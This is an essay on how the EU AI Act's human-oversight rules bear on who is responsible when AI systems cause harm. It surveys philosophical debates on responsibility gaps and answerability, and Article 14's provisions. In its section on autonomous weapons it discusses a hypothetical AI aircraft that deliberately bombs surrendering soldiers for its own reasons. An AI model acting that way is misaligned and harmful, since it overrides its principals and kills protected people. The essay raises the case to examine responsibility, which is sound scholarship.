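# Human oversight and responsibility under the EU AI Act: when a person's control over an AI system's actions is too remote to hold that person accountable

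## What it takes to hold a person responsible for what an AI system does

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that at least one person supervises an AI system and can usually influence what it does or undo its effects. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires oversight for high-risk AI systems, which are subject to its strictest duties and include many tools for recruitment, education, medicine and policing. The Act divides most of the work between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or commissions its development, and then supplies it to others or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. When an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the employee assigned to monitor the rankings is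 the overseer.

The overseer's job is to prevent harm. When harm happens anyway, the overseer is often the person nearest to it, and so the obvious one to hold responsible. In *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024) asked at what point people's control over an action becomes so remote that they "can no longer or should no longer" take responsibility for it. Their question arose from the observation that many AI systems do work that people did before. One can therefore start with a person who controls the whole task and trace what happens to that control as software takes over one part after another. Neither the paper nor the Act specifies the point at which the person stops being responsible.

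A person can no longer take responsibility for what an AI system does when the basic conditions for responsibility are not met, for example because she could not have changed the outcome or foreseen it. Her job title does not change this. A person who meets the conditions should no longer take responsibility when it would be unfair or unwise to hold her to it. Suppose an overseer had the time and information to catch one wrong rejection among four hundred applications, and missed it. She is responsible for the miss, but it may still be unfair to hold her solely responsible for the rejection if the provider knew that the software went wrong about once in four hundred cases and relied on people like her to deal with the errors.

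Whether it is wise to hold an overseer responsible depends on how doing so will affect what she and others do next time. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that an overseer who has to file a report after every override, and who doubts that she could defend it, may let the system's output stand. They also expect the opposite effect, since people who feel accountable may pay closer attention. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure which effect is larger.

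Calero Valdez and colleagues feared that the AI Act could shift the burden of liability onto end users, an unintended effect like the cookie banners that followed the EU's data-protection regulation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem inside organisations. Badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, and when something fails, the overseer can become a scapegoat for designers or the organisation. Such a scapegoat usually fails the first test, since she is held responsible because she is at hand, although she cannot bear the responsibility.

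### Answering, deserving blame and paying

Responsibility comes in several kinds, and a person can have one without another. Someone is answerable for a harm if others may properly demand that she explain and justify her part in it. Someone is blameworthy if it is appropriate to blame her, which normally requires some fault. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) uses the case to distinguish kinds of responsibility. The driver is not blameworthy, because he took all the care a driver should. He is still answerable to the child's parents, who may ask him what happened and what precautions he took, and he would do them a further wrong if he shrugged and called it bad luck. Whether he is liable depends on the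 law. He owes nothing if the law requires fault, but under strict liability he must pay however careful he was. His insurer may have a duty to pay, though nobody expects the insurer to justify the accident. If he had been reading his phone and by luck hit no one, he would deserve blame but owe no compensation.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish two answers a person can give for her conduct, a justification and an excuse. A person who justifies her conduct denies that it was wrong. A person who excuses it admits that something went wrong but explains why blaming her would still be unfair, for instance because she could not reasonably have known. If she can offer neither, she is open to blame. For the overseer who let the wrong rejection through, "the application really was weak" would be a justification, and "the screen never showed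 me the second page" would be an excuse.

The philosopher David Shoemaker disputes that the lorry driver has anything to answer for. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and this driver neither wanted to hit a child nor has any reason to drive differently in future. Kiener argues that the driver is answerable because this best explains what the driver ought to do after the accident, though he does not claim that the argument is conclusive. The dispute matters for AI because blame and answerability may end at different points. In an earlier essay, *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022), Kiener asked whether people's wish to blame someone for harm done by AI should be satisfied or overcome, and suggested that in some areas losing blame might be no great loss. Losing the explanations that people owe one another could be more serious.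 Overseers may therefore still owe an explanation even where there is reason to stop blaming them.

### Four conditions, three of them for responsibility

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, arrived at the conditions of responsibility by asking when human oversight works. They took its main aim to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk, they reasoned, only if she has causal power (some action open to her would avert it), epistemic access (she knows the risk is there and which action would help), self-control (she is able to go through with the action) and fitting intentions (she wants to). They count an overseer as effective only if she has all four.

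Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. An overseer lacks it if the stop button does not work or if the organisation ignores the overseer's objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive. Halting an entire production line for no reason would be foolish, but a worker who could do it has a real option. On that view, an employee who would be reprimanded for an override still has causal power. The power needed depends on the job. A person who works beside an assembly robot may need a way to stop it at once, while someone who checks software recommendations on university admissions may need only to be able to disregard them and report problems to the provider.

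Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and what would avert it. The overseer needs a fair idea of what the system is doing, how it might go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would bring about. Sometimes she also needs social or cultural knowledge to recognise the harm. She does not need certainty. A doctor with little experience of a disease may lack this access because she cannot tell when diagnostic software is wrong. Having the relevant information does not guarantee access either. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit the score, and so may know the case less well than she thinks.

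The third condition, self-control, is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep, drugs or a seizure can remove it, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues describe a person monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles on which so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Her controls may work perfectly, her screens may show everything and she may be unimpaired, but the job demands a kind of attention that people cannot keep up. Reflexes do count as self-controlled on this account, so a worker who hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot would injure a colleague has made a decision.

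Effective oversight requires fitting intentions, but moral responsibility does not. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions software and deliberately overrules it when it ranks people of colour highly. His oversight is harmful, but he has power over the outcome, knows what he is doing and acts freely, so he is clearly responsible for it. Sterz and colleagues therefore treat the first three conditions as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility, and summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. These three conditions are close to the usual ones listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences and freedom to choose.

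If the formula holds, an organisation cannot make a person responsible just by appointing her, because an overseer without power, knowledge or self-control can neither reduce the risk nor fairly take the blame. It would also follow that, by requiring effective oversight in Article 14, the AI Act requires conditions in which an overseer can be responsible.

However, the formula is true largely by definition, since Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as meeting the three conditions. A reader who agrees with Kiener about the lorry driver will say that the conditions determine who deserves blame but not who owes an answer. Some philosophers argue that with AI the conditions may fail for everyone at once, leaving a responsibility gap. Sterz and colleagues also warn against treating their definition as a blueprint for the law, where the meaning of "responsibility" varies from one field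 to the next. Each condition comes in degrees, and they ask for "sufficient" power and knowledge but deliberately leave open how much is sufficient, because the amount needed differs between a factory floor and an admissions office. An investigator can therefore use the conditions to decide what to look for after a harm, but not to find the exact point at which control has become too remote.

More than one person can meet these conditions, which makes them useful in complicated cases. If an overseer and a deployer both had power over a risk, knew about it and could act, both are responsible, and neither can use the other as an excuse. The definition currently covers only individuals, so applying it to an organisation means either adapting it or asking which people inside the organisation met the conditions.

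### Approving decisions and supervising a system

Which condition is likely to fail depends partly on the overseer's role in the process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate from a switch. A person is a gate if the system cannot produce a decision without her, for example because she has to approve each one. She is a switch if the system runs by itself and she can step in to stop or change it. The difference can look small on a screen. Software that acts once the user agrees has a gate, and software that acts unless the user objects within a set time has a switch. Engineers often call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", although many writers use the terms loosely.

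Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone with the preparation and position to monitor a running system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case and does so without looking is necessary to the process but is not an overseer by this definition. One person can both oversee a system and carry out a required step in the process, but those duties can conflict. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a human-resources manager has to pick the best candidates with the help of a ranking tool and also correct the tool's unfairness. If the only way to correct it is to invite candidates who look weaker, she cannot fulfill both duties.

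A person who must approve each action has causal power almost by definition, because nothing happens without her approval, but routine wears away her knowledge of the individual case. A person who monitors the system and can stop it has to notice a problem before she can use that power. She may have to watch for hours in which nothing goes wrong, a task people do badly (Gaube et al.).

Overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The bias is most likely with systems that work well, because it is then reasonable to attend to something else. Sterz and colleagues treat it primarily as damage to epistemic access. They add that a long run without mishaps can produce what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness", which might be a failure of self-control or of intentions. Blame depends on which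 of these descriptions fits. An overseer may have an excuse if the system distorted her picture of the case or if she could not keep her attention on the task. She has a much weaker excuse if she no longer cares whether the system is right. Deciding which description fits takes evidence about the particular person. In the cases that follow, the same three conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) apply to overseers, deployers and providers.

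## The argument that nobody may be responsible, and the replies

When an overseer lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm, one can usually look for someone else who had them, such as the provider that built the system or the deployer that chose to use it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with machines that learn, this search can fail. Of the philosophers who have replied since, some deny his conclusion, others accept the danger and look for designs that avoid it, and at least one thinks a responsibility gap can be welcome.

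### Machines that learn

Matthias starts from the idea that a person is responsible only for what she controls. She has control if she knows the relevant facts, can decide freely and has more than one course of action. These requirements are close to the three conditions of responsibility that Sterz and colleagues use.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. A person who uses the machine according to the manual accepts responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For simple objects, common knowledge replaces the manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if it explodes.

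Sometimes nobody has control of a machine. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. The radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss, as it does with other accidents. Such cases are rare with ordinary machines, but he argues that learning machines produce them regularly.

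Suppose the vehicle records what each stretch of terrain looked like and how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its own route. If it then drives into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the choice rested on what the vehicle recorded after it landed. Some lifts in tall office buildings pose the same problem because they learn the building's traffic by trial and error. One might strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually settle into an efficient routine, but cannot predict what it will do on a particular morning.

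Matthias does not expect better engineering to restore control. The author of a conventional program writes every line and can find any mistake in it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers, so its developer can test it but cannot read off what it has or hasn't learned. If the system goes on learning while people use it, the tests go out of date. The system learns by making errors, so a developer who wants it to improve has to let it make some. Matthias also rejects an appeal to averages, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, the executive can still be stranded in one.

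He also considers putting a person in charge of the machine, but thinks this fails when the machine has better information than its supervisor, or works too fast and with too many variables for her to follow. His example is software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. One could require a pathologist to confirm every diagnosis, but a clinic with a pathologist would not need the software. This is an objection to human oversight in general, because organisations often buy AI systems to do what their staff cannot do, or cannot do fast enough.

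Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines to be responsible for what they do, and he calls the result a responsibility gap. He thinks people will not give the machines up, so society must find a way to deal with the gap unless it is willing to blame people for things they could not control.

Much depends on whether a person must foresee the specific harm or only the kind of harm. The maker of the lift cannot know that it will strand this executive today, but does know that a lift that learns by trial and error will strand somebody. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but sets this aside as a separate point. Critics can reply that it is the main point. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, then a provider that releases a system known to make errors has foreseen them, and so has a deployer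 that knowingly adopts it. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. Nobody could have predicted the gallop, but anyone who sells a robot that runs around a flat can predict that it may hit someone.

### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons by considering the possible culprits one at a time. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

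If the programmers were negligent, they are to blame. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can by its nature make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

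Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really selects its own targets, the officer's orders influence its choice but do not determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish her for that choice.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow ties responsibility to punishment, and argues that nothing counts as punishment unless its target can suffer in a way that moves us. For a machine to meet this condition, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it if we punished it and then learned that it was innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would no longer spare anyone's life. He doubts that machines will ever reach this point. For the foreseeable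 future, he expects autonomous weapons to remain like child soldiers, who have enough will of their own that their commanders do not control them, but too little understanding to be responsible for what they do.

Matthias thinks people will have to accept the responsibility gap, but Sparrow thinks they should avoid creating it. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

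Sparrow concedes that requiring a human to approve every attack would solve the problem in the short to medium term, but he does not expect the requirement to last. Combat may become too fast for human decisions, an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its overseer, and any army that removes the human gains an advantage over those that do not. He also raises a harder case, in which the human keeps the final decision. A fighter pilot sees icons that an AI system has marked as friend or foe, and fires based on them. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icons were wrong. An employee who relies on software to rank job applicants is in a similar position, though she usually has more time.

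The rest of Sparrow's argument transfers less easily. It applies to machines that act on ends of their own, and he grants that the weapons of 2007 were more like artillery. Ranking software has no such ends, so by his reasoning about artillery, the people who chose to use it would be responsible. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, object to the argument even where it does apply. They hold that the crucial moral question about such weapons is whether they distribute the risks of war fairly, rather than who is responsible. They think that some weapons could do so.

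### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners against autonomous weapons demanded that humans keep "meaningful control" over them, without specifying what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that a person can be "in the loop" and still lack control, for instance if her only task is to press a button whenever a light comes on. She may also influence the outcome but lack the psychological capacity to respond well, or misunderstand what the system can do.

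Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of meaningful human control adapts an idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls her action if it comes from a decision process that is her own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to actions that people carry out through machines. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Their tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understands the system and its moral significance.

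An employer might use software to rank job applicants. It wants people who can do the work, and it does not want to penalise parents for taking leave. One can test whether the software tracks these reasons by changing a reason and seeing whether the ranking changes with it. If the job comes to require a driving licence, applicants without one should rank lower. If two applicants differ only in that one took parental leave, they should rank equally, because the employer sees no reason to prefer either. Software that handles the licence correctly but marks down the parent tracks only some of the employer's reasons.

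Baum and colleagues describe such failures by distinguishing proximal reasons, which bear on the immediate action, from distal reasons, which are the plans, values and commitments behind it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Giulio Mecacci, a self-driving car brakes, merges and yields correctly but still defeats its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

Now suppose the employee who oversees the rankings sees only a list of names, while a product manager at the software company knows that the tool misreads career breaks. The tool's decisions trace back to the manager, not the overseer. If instead the software company bought the underlying model from another firm, and nobody at either firm knows how it treats career breaks, the decisions trace back to nobody. The tool is then outside meaningful human control, even if a person approves every rejection.

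Classical engineering measures control by the causal link between a controller and a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* instead presents control as depending on how closely the machine's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons. This changes when control counts as remote, since by this measure a designer who never sees an individual case can have more control than a clerk who signs off every case.

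Meaningful human control is a standard for building systems, however, so it is of limited use after a harm. If the system met the standard, someone can be asked to answer for the harm. If it did not, Matthias's gap remains, although one can criticise whoever built or bought the system. The standard also leaves open whose reasons the system should track. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians, points out that applying this condition requires first deciding which principles and values a clinical system should follow. A hospital's managers, doctors and patients might choose differently.

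Even a person who satisfies the tracing condition may not foresee a particular failure. She understands the system in general and may know that it sometimes fails, but she cannot tell from this when it is failing. So the condition identifies someone well placed to take responsibility, but it does not show that she would deserve blame.

### Denying the gap, moving it or welcoming it

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and he counts both the duty to explain oneself and exposure to blame as responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate four things that may be missing when organisations use AI. There may be nobody to blame, nobody able to explain a decision to the person it affects, no public official who can account for it to citizens, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent harm. Matthias's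 argument mainly concerns blame, and whether he is right about that doesn't settle whether the other three are missing.

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that people have always adapted, and he thinks it can accommodate new kinds of technology. When a ranking tool wrongly rejects someone, she can demand an explanation from the employer, press the company to correct the tool and insist that the employer stop using it until then. These are all ways of holding someone responsible, and none of them requires a culprit who foresaw the error. On this view, Matthias found a gap because he considered only one kind of responsibility.

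The flexibility of Tigard's account is also its weakness. Correcting a tool is more like repairing it than holding someone responsible, and Sparrow's argument about punishment is a reason to doubt that a machine can be held responsible. Tigard can point to the people who answer for the tool, but then he needs to explain why a particular person who did nothing wrong owes an answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject what they call "deflationism", the attempt to dismiss the gap as a false problem.

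Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), argue that there are no responsibility gaps. A gap would exist only if somebody deserved blame for a harm but nobody was a fitting target for that blame. In their view, some harms are blameless and so leave no gap. When blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on the designers, manufacturers or regulators who let a dangerous machine into use. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent.

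Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a control gap, a shortfall between the causal control a machine has over events and the moral control it should have or imitate. A self-driving car that can steer through traffic but cannot recognise a child in the road has a control gap, even if it never hits a child. They argue that people have a duty to close such gaps, and they list four ways to do so: meaningful human control, safety engineering, social control and giving artificial agents moral agency. On this view, human oversight is one way to make a system acceptably safe, and it need not supply a person to blame.

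This proposal directs attention to what people can still change. It is less helpful to someone who has been harmed when it turns out that nobody is to blame, because she may still want to know why it happened and who will explain it to her. It also needs a standard of acceptable risk, and a provider, an employer and a rejected applicant may not agree on one.

John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps can occur and argues, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that people should sometimes welcome them. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important. For example, a doctor may have one ventilator and two patients who need it. She can persuade herself that the choice is not really tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it and live with the guilt. Each response has drawbacks. Danaher suggests that delegating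 the choice to a machine may have fewer drawbacks than delegating it to another person, since nobody then has to carry the guilt, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

Danaher's argument bears directly on when a person should no longer take responsibility even though she could. The three conditions cannot answer that half of Calero Valdez and colleagues' question. The doctor has power, knowledge and self-control, so she can be responsible. Danaher would spare her because the burden seriously harms her and does little good for the patients.

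This reason applies only to tragic choices. An employer that rejects a qualified applicant because its software misread her CV has made a mistake, and she would not be comforted to know that nobody feels guilty about it. An organisation might also describe ordinary decisions as tragic to avoid explaining them. And someone still decides to let a machine make the choice, so that person can owe an explanation for that decision even if nobody is responsible for what the machine then chose.

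### Answering without fault

Kiener agrees with Matthias that there may be nobody to blame for a harm, but denies that nobody is responsible. He argues for strict moral answerability, which, like strict liability, does not require fault. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener holds that the driver must still answer to the child's parents, and he extends this view to AI.

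He explains that answering for a harm takes more than an eyewitness's report, because it means giving one's own reasons. A short answer such as "I did my best, and it was beyond my control" may be enough if it is true, because it also assures the family that the driver takes their loss seriously.

He then proposes a sufficient condition. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Drivers have an obligation to guard against collisions. The lorry driver did everything this obligation required and still caused a collision, so he meets both parts of the condition.

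Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner to explain why the obligation still matters after the driver has fulfilled it. Gardner held that when someone fails to act on a reason, even justifiably, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today but cannot should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver's precautions were meant to protect people like this child but failed, so the next best thing he can now do is face the parents and answer their questions.

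David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer only for what she had a chance to avoid. She must have been able to respond to the reasons against what she did, and have had the opportunity to do so in that situation. She has no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable, as when a driver has no reason to brake until it is too late.

Kiener's reply, which Baum and colleagues adopt, is that the driver had no chance to respond at the moment of the accident but had an earlier chance to take precautions, by checking his brakes or driving slowly past a school. The reasons for taking these precautions are the same reasons that count against hitting a child, so in taking them he was already responding to those reasons. Anyone obliged to guard against a type of harm therefore has the opportunity that Shoemaker demands, including a person who sets limits for an AI agent before it acts.

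The reply shows that the driver had a chance to respond to the reasons against the harm. Shoemaker could answer that the driver responded well and so has nothing to answer for. He could also agree that a driver who shrugs off the death behaves badly, but explain this as a new wrong committed after the accident. Kiener does not think it matters whether the driver's duties after the accident are new or left over from before. Shoemaker has reason to disagree, because a new duty to be considerate would not show that the driver was ever responsible for the death. Kiener (2025) defends the view in a book that starts from the lorry driver case.

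### Too many people to ask

If people can be answerable without being at fault, many people are answerable for what an AI system does. Kiener describes a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet surfaces. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable because both contributed to the crash and had an obligation to guard against crashes. Testers, interface designers, safety consultants and the officials who approved the car may be answerable too.

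Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, holds that responsibility is not divided like a pie, so adding people does not reduce anyone's responsibility. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible. The case is different for someone who would have caused the harm but did not. If Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same a moment later, only Dan has to answer for it.

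Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, which creates a dilemma. It is impractical to demand an answer from everybody who contributed, but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. He suggests that people could volunteer. If Carol volunteers to take responsibility, others can question her without having picked her arbitrarily. A person who contributed more may also have a stronger duty to answer, so it may be right to approach that person first. Baum and colleagues regard the problem as manageable because the responsible people exist and one only has to decide in what order to question them.

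In practice, the first person asked to explain may be whoever is easiest to find. The overseer's name is on the file, while the engineer works for another company and perhaps in another country. If people treat the overseer's willingness to explain as an admission of guilt, she may become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she barely controlled. Kiener argues that people should answer first and be blamed only if their answers reveal a fault. This is a sound rule, but it works only if employers and courts follow it.

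Some philosophers will reply that the gap remains as long as nobody deserves blame. Kiener asks why anyone would need blame once people have a fair way to demand answers. That question is hard to answer when the harm was an honest accident. It is easier when a company has released many systems that each cause small harms, because a person could receive a courteous explanation every time and reasonably want something more.

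### A careful overseer and a failure nobody saw coming

Suppose an employee oversees software that ranks job applicants. She has the training, time and authority to override it, and she checks the sample of rejections that her employer assigns her. One week the software starts to misread CVs in a new file format and ranks those applicants last. No earlier test covered the format, and none of the affected CVs appears in her sample. Thirty qualified people receive rejections before anyone notices. She has causal power and self-control but no epistemic access to the error, although everyone knows that the software sometimes rejects people wrongly.

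| Position | The overseer | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Not responsible, because she could neither predict nor control the error | Possibly nobody, if the provider could not predict it either |
| Sparrow | Uncertain, like the pilot who relies on wrong icons | Those who chose to use the software, since it has no ends of its own |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Responsible only if she properly understood the software | Anyone in the chain who did; if there is no one, the software was not under meaningful control |
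| Tigard | Open to questions, without being a culprit | The provider and employer must explain and correct the error |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | Blameless | Blameless if the risk was acceptable; otherwise blame falls on those who built or approved the software |
| Danaher | No special reason to spare her, since the rejections were mistakes and not tragic choices | The same |
| Shoemaker | Not answerable, unless the episode gives her reason to work differently | Depends on whether the harm reflects their judgement |
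| Kiener | Not blameworthy, but answerable if she contributed to the harm | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to guard against wrongful rejections |

She is not to blame under any of these positions. They differ on whether she owes the thirty applicants an explanation, and on whether it matters if nobody is to blame.

Kiener's prediction is the least certain, because his condition requires a causal contribution and he sets aside the problem of omissions. An overseer who fails to stop a harm has usually omitted to act. If a cause is whatever makes a difference, she contributed, because the applicants would have had a fair reading if she had opened their files. If causing something means transferring energy to it, as some philosophers hold, only the people who built, configured or ran the software contributed, and she did not. A person's contribution is easier to show if she approves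 each rejection, since the rejection goes out because of something she did. If she only monitors the software and can stop it, the answer depends on a disputed theory of causation. Kiener notes that philosophers who drop the causal requirement would hold even more people responsible, because the duty to guard against the harm could then be enough.

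## What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The AI Act places nearly all of its duties on organisations rather than on individual overseers. Providers must build systems that people can oversee, and deployers must choose suitable overseers and support them. Whether an overseer has the power, knowledge and self-control to be responsible therefore depends largely on how well these organisations meet their duties. The Act does not settle whether a careful overseer owes anyone an explanation for a failure she could not see.

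The Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended it in July 2026. The amendment postponed the articles on human oversight (Article 14), providers' duties (Article 16) and deployers' duties (Article 26) until December 2027 at the earliest, but left their wording unchanged.

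### Which systems need an overseer

Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product-safety law covers and that needs an assessment by an outside body. A system is also high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or asylum. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

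A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its sales material shows the software ranking job applicants. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission counts those uses as intended.

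Under the Commission's draft, a high-risk system remains high-risk when a person is involved in the process, even as the final decision-maker. Otherwise an employer could escape the duty to make oversight work by pointing to someone who clicks "approve". The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers linked systems and AI agents, which take many steps on their own, if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

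An Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk. This exception can apply, for example, to software that checks a decision a person has already made and is not meant to replace or influence that decision without proper human review. The provider decides whether the exception applies. It must document its reasoning, which national authorities may ask to see, but no authority has to approve the decision before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on software that its provider meant only as support. Article 14 does not address this problem, because it does not apply once the provider has decided that the system is not high-risk.

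The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and extended the consultation to 23 July. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026). In early December the draft still appeared to be the latest version.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

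Article 14 has five paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as they stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A ranking tool that shows only a list of names would probably fail this requirement, since nobody could tell from the list that the tool misreads career breaks. The Act does not define "effectively", which causes much of the uncertainty about Article 14.

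Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providing someone to blame is not part of that aim. Oversight covers both the system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using a tool built for junior posts to choose managers. It matters most where risks persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include good data, accuracy and cybersecurity. The overseer's role is therefore to catch errors that the provider could not remove. Some of these errors will be poorly understood, and she may be no better placed to spot them than the provider was.

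Paragraph 3 requires measures that fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build a measure into the system where this is technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, a ranking tool could have a built-in measure that hides its score until the employee has recorded her own view of a CV, but only the employer can limit how many CVs she reviews in a day. The provider must identify both kinds of measure before it supplies the system, when it may know little about the workplaces where people will use it.

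Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Most of these support one of the three conditions of responsibility.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Condition it supports | Example with software that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Epistemic access | The overseer knows that the tool misreads some career breaks, and notices when parents suddenly fall in the rankings |
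| (b) Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system | Epistemic access, and self-control to a small extent | A reminder appears after she has accepted fifty rankings in a row |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | She knows that a score of 70 measures similarity to past employees, and is not a 70% chance of doing the job well |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power | She moves a low-ranked applicant to the interview list |
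| (e) Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Causal power | She halts the tool before it sends out more rejections |

Ability (d) lets the overseer change a single result, which suits someone who approves each decision. Ability (e) lets her stop the whole system, which suits someone who monitors it as it runs. An overseer may need both. If the tool has started to misread a new file format, overriding one ranking leaves the fault in place, and stopping the tool does nothing for the people it has already rejected. Reversing its outputs under (d) can help them, but only if the employer is willing to withdraw the rejections. A stop must also leave the system in a safe state, so an assembly robot holding a heavy part must not drop it.

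Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 sets a number of people or forbids the deployer to act without their approval. Either person can block the action by refusing, so each has causal power over it. If both approve a poor match, neither can use the other's approval as an excuse. But two people who look at the same blurred image may make the same mistake, and the paragraph does not require the second person to have more information than the first.

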